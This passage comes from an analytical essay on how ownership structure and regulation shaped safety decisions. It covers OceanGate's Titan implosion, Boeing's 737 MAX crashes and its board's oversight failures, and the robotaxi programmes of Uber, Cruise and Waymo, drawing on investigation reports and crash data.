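OceanGate applied for neither certification nor a research designation for the Titan. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush said he would register the Titan in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and that he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard caused trouble. After learning in 2019 that the Bahamas required submersibles to have classification, OceanGate dropped the plan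 to register the Titan there. A Bahamian subsidiary ran the expeditions, but the Titan was not registered in any country.

The U.S. Coast Guard considers the Titan to have been subject to US inspection all along, because it was an American-owned vessel carrying paying passengers. Working far from shore mainly made enforcement less likely, and the Coast Guard district responsible for rescues at the wreck did not know about the dives. Prior approval is a weak check if a company can skip applying without anyone noticing, which would be much harder to do with a rocket launch.

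The law also had gaps. The main international safety treaty covers ships carrying more than 12 passengers, and the International Maritime Organization's guidelines for submersibles are voluntary. Canada had no specific rules for building or operating submersibles that carry people. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, Canada's transport department knew that the Titan was operating from Newfoundland but did not know that it was unregistered, and never inspected it.

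### The bang on Dive 80

OceanGate built a second hull and took it on 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before carrying customers to the Titanic in 2021. The company's safety manual let the mission director, who supervised each dive from the surface, decide whether to cancel it, but Rush often overrode these decisions. On a dive in July 2021, the system for dropping the Titan's weights failed, and the mission director repeatedly gave instructions to release the whole weight tray so that the submersible could surface. Rush refused because there was no spare tray and losing it could disrupt later expeditions. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours, until corrosion released the emergency weights. The crew eventually managed to drop the weights without losing the tray.

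On 15 July 2022, during Dive 80, the Titan became caught on the Titanic's wreckage. The crew freed it but continued the tour, although the surface team had ordered them to return. At the end of the dive the people aboard heard a loud bang. When a contractor passed on customers' worries about the noise and her own concerns about navigation, an OceanGate director told her she had "a bad attitude". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

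Sensors that measured how much the hull deformed under pressure gave different readings after Dive 80. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated, and that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service immediately. Instead, the company made three more dives that season. The hull suffered further damage, of unknown origin, after Dive 82.

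OceanGate left the Titan exposed to the weather in Newfoundland over the winter. In earlier years the company had carried the submersible on the deck of a support ship, but in 2023 it towed the Titan behind the ship for almost 3,000 nautical miles in total. The hull failed on Dive 88 at a depth of about 3,346 metres.

The Canadian investigators put more emphasis on gradual wear. They think each dive probably added damage until the cylinder gave way. In that case the hull had a limited life even without the events of Dive 80, and OceanGate had never established how long it would last.

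Rush was the primary investor and risked his own life on the dives, so Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about founders with small stakes does not explain his decisions well. The U.S. Coast Guard blames overconfidence and pressure to keep operating. OceanGate spent customers' payments as they arrived and could not afford refunds, and in 2023 it asked employees to go without pay temporarily. Rush's willingness to dive suggests that he believed the hull was safe. Because he controlled the company, it acted on that belief even when his own specialists disagreed.

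### Rush's case against the rules

OceanGate set out its reasons for avoiding classification in a 2019 blog post:

1. Most accidents at sea come from human error, which classification does little to prevent.
2. Classification societies can take years to approve a new design, and having to educate outsiders about each innovation is "anathema" to working quickly.
3. OceanGate's own risk checks and real-time monitoring of the hull would cover dangers that an annual survey would miss.

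The second point has some merit. Classification societies had no rules for a carbon-fibre hull under deep-sea pressure, and approval would have been slow. According to The Jerusalem Post, the retired captain who chaired the Coast Guard inquiry wants clear options for operators with new concepts as well as firmer oversight.

The Titan was lost because its hull failed, not because of human error on the dive. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the hull had multiple defects and was too weak, and that OceanGate did not know its real strength because it had not tested it adequately. Independent testing is meant to find such problems. Rush himself said of working outside established designs that "it's really hard to tell how far outside the box you really are", and that difficulty is a good reason to have someone else test the design.

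OceanGate also neglected the operational checks it claimed were better than classification. Its manual required the mission director to cancel a dive after three serious problems, but investigators found no dive cancelled under this rule. Rush once had the crew fasten the Titan's 3,500-pound front dome with four bolts instead of 18 to save time. The bolts later broke as a ship hauled the submersible aboard, and the dome fell off.

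An engineer from the University of Washington laboratory that had worked with OceanGate testified that Titan's monitoring system could help staff judge the hull's condition between dives, but could not predict a sudden failure during one. Rush had told people that it would warn the pilot before the hull failed. Employees said that 30 to 50 acoustic "hits", or noises from the hull, meant the pilot should turn back, but investigators found no written rule and no dive that ended for this reason. Rush's solo dive in 2018 had produced 153 acoustic incidents per sensor. OceanGate announced that the dive "completely" validated its engineering, less than six months before a pilot found the crack in the hull.

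The strain readings changed in 2022, 11 months before the implosion. To act on this warning, OceanGate needed someone to analyse the data correctly and someone with the authority to ground the submersible. Rush had that authority but continued the dives.

### Recommendations and changes since

Investigators said that Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived (Michigan Public, 2025). The Coast Guard inquiry made 17 recommendations to strengthen oversight of submersibles, improve coordination between federal agencies and close gaps in international policy, according to HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*. The National Transportation Safety Board asked the Coast Guard to commission an expert study, write regulations for these vessels based on it, update its 1993 guidance, and propose making the international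 guidelines mandatory.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada made six recommendations. The broadest would apply the international guidelines to every submersible with people aboard that is registered in Canada, operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. The last condition would have covered the Titan on its final dive.

Regulators have already made some changes. The Coast Guard cancelled the research designations of OceanGate's two other submersibles after the company sold them. In a bulletin published in April 2026, Canada's transport department set out its requirements for passenger submersibles and asked operators to report their dives, but the bulletin is not enforceable. The international guidelines were still voluntary when the Canadian investigators reported in June 2026.

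## Boeing's 737 MAX: a fatal release without a controlling founder

No one at Boeing had the power that Stockton Rush had at OceanGate. Many investors held Boeing's shares, its chief executives were professional managers whom the board could dismiss, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve a new airliner before it could carry passengers. Even so, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

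Most of the detail comes from two documents. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the first, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from internal records and interviews. The second is Vice Chancellor Zurn's 2021 Delaware ruling in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, whose facts come from the shareholders' complaint and its attached documents and were never tested at trial.

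### The board's decision in 2011

In 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a fuel-efficient competitor to the 737. Boeing could design a new aircraft, which might take a decade, or put larger engines on the 737 in about six years. The board approved the new engines in August 2011. The directors asked about schedules, engine options and contract penalties, but according to three people at the meeting, none asked how the engines would affect safety. The board then authorised the chief executive to settle the final design and deliver the aircraft without returning to the directors, so they had no planned role in the release decision.

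### How MCAS worked

The larger engines sat differently on the wings, and in some conditions they made the nose rise too far. Boeing tried aerodynamic changes first. When those failed, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes it worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.
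2. The sensor failed and gave a reading that was much too high.
3. MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which forced the nose down.
4. The pilots brought the nose back up, but the false reading continued and MCAS activated again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.
5. The aircraft entered a dive from which the pilots could not recover.

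As first designed, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a high angle of attack alone could activate it, and gave it more power to move the stabilizer. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after this change.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the use of the switches. The next day's crew searched their handbook, which did not mention MCAS.

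An alert that the two sensors disagreed might also have helped. The approved design included one, but in August 2017 Boeing discovered that it did not work on most of the fleet. The company planned to fix the software in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA about the fault. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty software.

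### Training costs and the missing manual pages

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing owed a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

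This goal influenced both the design and how Boeing described it. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading, which could have helped the aircraft detect a false sensor signal. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. The same year, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

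In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, in line with federal guidance, and rated a hazardous MCAS failure as almost inconceivable.

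Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told House staff that he had not known about this test, nor that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Rush had heard his specialists' warnings and rejected them, whereas the warnings at Boeing had not reached Teal.

The studies linking earnings pressure to workplace injuries could not identify individual decisions, but Boeing's records show that managers rejected a safety feature partly to avoid a training requirement. The records do not show that anyone knowingly accepted a high risk of a crash. Boeing greatly underestimated this risk, and the people who could have corrected the estimate had reasons to keep costs down and stay on schedule.

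### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on a new airliner. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, check designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some representatives had identified the faults that later proved fatal. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false readings and MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and House staff found no evidence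 that any of them told the FAA.

Their silence did not always break the rules, which is a weakness in the system. The FAA relied on people who had seen the evidence but did not always have to report it, and whose careers depended on the company they were checking.

Having the FAA's own staff do all the work would not have fully solved the problem. House staff found cases where FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Boeing also withheld information from the agency. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.513 billion to resolve a criminal investigation into whether it had defrauded the FAA. That included $1.77 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the families of those who died.

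### Between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA chose to keep the MAX in service while they warned pilots and worked on new software. Boeing's first bulletin described the fault without naming MCAS, and the FAA deleted a reference to MCAS from its emergency directive. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Zurn cites an estimate of one crash every two to three years. If crashes occurred at random at that rate, the chance of another within the 132 days between the two accidents would have been 11% to 17%. This calculation ignores any benefit from the warnings to pilots, but the risk is very high for an airliner. The FAA repeatedly said that it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX.

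Boeing's directors did not press for a grounding either. Chief executive Dennis Muilenburg first wrote to them about the crash a week after it happened, saying that Boeing believed the fleet was safe. They first discussed the crash on an optional phone call on 23 November. The agenda for the December board meeting allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, less than two weeks before the second crash, the directors decided to delay any internal investigation, generally until the regulators had finished theirs.

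Other countries then grounded the MAX while Muilenburg lobbied President Trump to keep it flying. The FAA was the last major regulator to ground it, on 13 March.

### The oversight duty and the shareholders' suit

Delaware law requires directors to make only a good-faith effort to oversee their company, so they are not automatically liable when a product kills people. They can breach this duty, which dates from the Court of Chancery's decision in *Caremark* (1996), by having no system for reporting serious risks or by ignoring the warnings such a system produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to product safety. It allowed a suit over a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety.

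These suits rarely succeed. According to Mondaq (2021), Zurn called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. To sue without the board's consent, Boeing's shareholders had to allege specific facts showing that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

Zurn held that they had done so on both grounds. On the first, the complaint described a board with almost no view of aircraft safety:

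- None of the board's five committees had responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but never mentioned safety in connection with the MAX between its development and its grounding.
- Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and management's periodic reports did not cover it.
- Boeing's internal safety review board had no way of reporting to the directors, and no board committee reviewed employees' complaints about product safety.

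One such complaint, which the directors never heard about, came from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory. In June 2018 he wrote to the programme's general manager that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When he later said that the military would stop production over such problems, the manager allegedly replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

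On the second ground, Zurn treated the Lion Air crash as a warning the directors had ignored. The claims against Boeing's officers failed because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue them itself.

The ruling only allowed the suit to continue. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, less than a tenth of what Boeing had agreed to pay in the criminal case. Their insurers paid the full amount to the company. Such suits are also harder to bring in Texas, which lets companies limit them to larger shareholders.

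The board had already created a temporary committee on aircraft design and certification in April 2019 and a permanent safety committee that August. Attendance was poor at first, and the temporary committee's chair was the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions.

### Ownership and caution

The case against founder control relies partly on shareholders' power to remove a bad chief executive. Boeing's shareholders and directors had that power over Muilenburg, but before the second crash they had little reason to use it. The MAX was the fastest-selling aircraft in Boeing's history, and in February 2019 Muilenburg told the board that the share price had recently reached a record high. Investors knew about the orders but not about the simulator test. The board removed him as chairman in October 2019, and he left the company in December, nine months after the second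 crash. A founder with most of the votes could have resisted removal, but Boeing's board acted too late to prevent either crash.

Boeing's history also makes it hard to blame dispersed ownership for the crashes. According to the shareholders' complaint, engineers who put safety first ran Boeing until it bought McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997. Boeing had no controlling founder before or after the purchase. If the complaint is right, Boeing had both careful and careless management under the same kind of ownership. Dispersed ownership does not by itself produce caution, but one company's record cannot show whether a controlling founder would have done better or worse.

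### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers face penalties for interfering with these employees. The agency must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical new features.

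The FAA became more closely involved in new designs. It took almost a decade to approve the MAX 7, a smaller version of the MAX, and says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

Congress later required changes to the whole MAX fleet, including a computed angle-of-attack reading to supplement the physical sensors, according to an FAA notice. The deadlines depended on when the FAA approved a larger version, the MAX 10, which it did in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). A year after that approval, the FAA must stop clearing newly built MAX aircraft that lack the changes.

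The next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the accident as "exposing sloppy workmanship". The board's new safety committee did not prevent the accident, and a better design review would not have done so either.

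The FAA's final inspection didn't prevent the Alaska Airlines accident either. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to fly, and the FAA had taken over issuing these for the MAX in 2019. A government inspector, not a Boeing employee, had therefore cleared the aircraft. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 a month, which put direct pressure on Boeing's revenue. By comparison, the fines the agency sought for alleged violations around that time came to $3.1 million, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the production limit had risen to 47 a month by summer 2026.

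Boeing has since regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, at first sharing the work with the FAA in alternating weeks from September 2025. Since 20 July 2026, it has been allowed to issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA made this change after its inspectors and Boeing's had reported similar findings for eight months, and it says its staff can now look for problems earlier in production (FAA, 2026). In 2025 it also granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's wider authority to do certification work. The eight-month comparison concerned the quality of finished aircraft, so it is little evidence of whether Boeing's representatives would now report a design fault like the one in MCAS.

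## Uber, Cruise and Waymo: three robotaxi programmes under different owners

Uber needed no federal approval for the driving software in its test cars, whereas Boeing needed the FAA to approve the 737 MAX. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so any prior approval of a self-driving car comes from the states, and some states have required none.

Three companies, each controlled by different people, developed robotaxis (driverless taxis) under these rules. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, ran it until June 2017. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, ran it as a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM). Waymo belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and Google's two founders hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

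### Kalanick's votes and board seats

Kalanick held about 10% of Uber's stock and about 16% of its votes, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) in a lawsuit against him by Benchmark, one of Uber's largest investors. The Drive reported that his Class B shares carried ten votes each. But he owned only about 35% of the Class B shares, and Benchmark had about 20% of the votes, more than he did. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that he controlled a majority of the voting shares, which doesn't fit these figures.

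In June 2016 Uber gave Kalanick more protection by enlarging its board from eight voting directors to eleven and letting him choose the three new ones. Benchmark agreed to this change but later alleged that he had obtained its consent by hiding misconduct. Uber was then buying Otto, a self-driving start-up, for an estimated $680 million, and had hired investigators to check whether Otto's staff had kept confidential files from Google's self-driving project. Among other things, Benchmark alleged that Kalanick withheld the investigators' findings from the board. If so, Uber's directors had the same weakness as OceanGate's, because they relied on the founder for information about his own decisions.

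Kalanick had a strong reason to hurry. He had called self-driving cars "existential" for Uber, which could lose its business to a rival that didn't have to pay drivers.

In June 2017 a group of investors with about 40% of the votes demanded that Kalanick resign, and he did so on 20 June. The scandals behind their demand included allegations of sexual harassment at Uber and of stolen trade secrets, but not unsafe test cars. His resignation fits Hamdani and Kastiel's view that control based on standing disappears when investors lose faith. It also shows that investors can remove a founder without correcting a danger they don't know about.

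### From San Francisco to Arizona

Uber began offering self-driving rides in San Francisco on 14 December 2016, while Kalanick was still chief executive. It had no state permit to test autonomous vehicles. Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars required a person in the driver's seat, according to KQED. Quartz reported that one of the cars was filmed running a red light, and that a cycling group objected that Uber knew its cars made dangerous turns across bicycle lanes.

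California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars on 21 December, and Uber ended the service. The next day, Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). The DMV had overruled Kalanick within a week, but its decision applied only in California.

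Arizona's rules, set by a 2015 executive order from its governor, let companies test self-driving cars without applying and required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct the car if necessary. State officials later told investigators that they had collected no information from developers to monitor safety, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

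### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

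| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object. The system predicted that it would stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. The system predicted that the object would stay still or move along the next lane. |
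| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The system classified her as a bicycle in the car's path. It could no longer steer around her, and it held back braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer, which switched the system off. |
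| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The system failed to predict her path for two reasons. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had limited the car's emergency braking, so it didn't brake hard. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if it could avoid the collision within set limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

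The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these limits raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. If the car had started braking immediately but kept to Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the limits also restricted how quickly braking could build up. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With those changes, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph.

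The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the collision, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both compatibility problems before it resumed testing nine months after the collision.

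Uber was relying on the operator to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed several contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight.

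Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety. The unit had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, but NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved in the crash before it happened.

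### What Kalanick's successors inherited

Kalanick had stopped running Uber nine months before Herzberg died, and his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, came from outside the company. In October 2017 the board approved a plan to give every share one vote and make it harder for Kalanick to return as chief executive, according to Axios' *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick* (2017). BusinessLIVE's *Uber board reins in ousted CEO Travis Kalanick* (2017) explained that these changes depended on an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. That deal closed on 18 January 2018, according to Reuters' *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes* (2018), so Kalanick had lost his extra votes before the crash.

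Uber also removed two important safeguards after Kalanick left. Its test cars had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars.

In November, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own, according to a Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The engineers argued that sudden manoeuvres could surprise other drivers and that the operator would already have reacted to a real danger. But two days earlier, a product manager had circulated a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a major demonstration. The unit's leaders were also planning a ride for Khosrowshahi, and employees said they feared he would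 close the programme.

Kalanick's control can't directly explain these changes, because the managers who made them were trying to impress a professional chief executive. The threat of dismissal or closure, which is meant to discipline managers, may have made them less careful.

Khosrowshahi inherited a programme that was behind its competitors. Kalanick had moved it to a state without permit requirements and had described it as essential to Uber's survival. Some employees could earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. The NTSB didn't report whether the unit ever had a separate safety department under Kalanick, but it had none nine months after he left. Kalanick's successors had time to create one, so they share responsibility for its absence.

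The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed a warning to the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. He had no veto, and the cars stayed on the road.

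The NTSB's figures only partly support Miller's description. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes stopped the car because of shadows from tree branches, which Uber denied. If the employees were right, some of the rear-end collisions may have happened because Uber's cars braked unexpectedly.

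Uber suspended testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered it to stop a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then it had created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. Khosrowshahi told staff the company had "screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

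Arizona changed less. An executive order on 1 March 2018, before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a statement, within 60 days after testing began, that they met certain conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber didn't have to submit one because its car had an operator. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review the application before testing could begin. The state had not created such a process when the NTSB reported in November 2019.

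### Cruise: a founder who worked for General Motors

Vogt co-founded Cruise in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. GM owned most of the company and could choose its chief executive, as it did in December 2021 when it replaced Dan Ammann, a former GM president, with Vogt. Vogt had a founder's standing and technical authority, but no votes that could protect him from GM.

GM shared his ambitions. In 2021 it told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030, which would require very rapid expansion. GM had no controlling founder, and its shares carried one vote each.

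California required companies to get more permits than Arizona did. The DMV issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decided whether a company could charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's emergency services.

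Less than two months later, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software misclassified the second collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Cruise. The Cruise car may have been unable to avoid hitting her, as the company maintains, but its software caused the dragging by moving the car afterwards.

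Cruise then met with regulators and tried to show them a video that included the dragging. Fortune (2024), citing an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that connection problems sometimes interrupted the video and that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. They preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise sent the video to regulators over the following weeks, but it showed journalists an incomplete version because it wanted to shift blame to the human driver.

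Cruise kept its driverless cars in service for 22 days after the crash, until the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said that the company had withheld information and that its cars were not safe for public use. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension.

Quinn Emanuel's report, published in January 2024, criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to a second article in Fortune (2024). It also found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. That finding became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence an investigation.

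Quinn Emanuel's investigation also reveals little about whether GM tried to restrain Vogt. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's and almost nothing about what the two companies told each other. The report therefore can't show whether GM's directors asked about safety, encouraged expansion or were late to learn about the dragging.

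Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023, less than four weeks after the suspension. GM installed new managers and scaled back its plans. Smart Cities Dive lists inquiries by the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal road safety regulator and California's utilities commission. Cruise offered to settle with the utilities commission in January 2024, according to its filing (Cruise, 2024).

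Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and a $500,000 criminal fine. These were small sums compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. Cruise never again carried passengers without a safety driver, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition.

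California could suspend Cruise quickly after the crash because the company needed the state's permission to operate, and the state could withdraw that permission without first winning a long dispute over whether the cars were defective. But California had approved the wider service less than two months earlier, and its permit process had not revealed how the software would respond to a person under the car.

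### How Waymo decides on a release

In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By contrast, Uber founded its self-driving unit in 2015 and was carrying passengers in test cars the next year, though with people ready to take over.

Waymo also tested in Arizona, under the same loose rules as Uber, so regulation doesn't explain why Waymo moved more slowly there. An early decision by Google may be more important. Google had tried a system that drove on highways under human supervision, but its own employees stopped paying attention, so it dropped the idea and worked on cars that would not need a human to take over. This delayed a commercial product, but meant that the product would not depend on the kind of supervision that failed in Tempe.

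Before a release, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company's published method covers the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and how staff operate the service. Staff compare results from simulation, test tracks and public roads with criteria for acceptable risk, and senior managers decide whether the evidence is good enough. A new city or a faster type of road can require further evidence even if the car is the same.

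This is a more systematic process than Uber had in 2018, but Waymo chooses the criteria and its own managers judge whether the system meets them. The published method does not prove that a safety specialist could stop a launch if Waymo's chief executives wanted to proceed.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. In an earlier version of Waymo's analysis, the human rate for one type of crash involving airbags was 2.00 per million miles in Austin and 0.94 in Phoenix. Using a national average instead could therefore make the same cars look better or worse.

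The latest analysis covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The first two columns of figures below come from Waymo, and the last is calculated from them.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Estimated number of crashes avoided | Implied number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
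| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 305 | about 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | about 155 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 76 | about 6 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 84% | 48 | about 9 |

The figure for serious crashes depends on only about three events, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers. If the human estimate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 82% to 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement. An earlier Waymo analysis, at 170 million miles, found a similar reduction of 92%.

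A Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, compared types of crash and found the biggest improvement in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%).

These intervals account for chance, but not for errors in the estimated human crash rate. Many minor crashes between human drivers go unreported, for example, so researchers must adjust for them. Only an error much larger than the usual uncertainty about human crash rates would eliminate differences of this size. Waymo produced the comparisons itself, though it shares its data with outside researchers.

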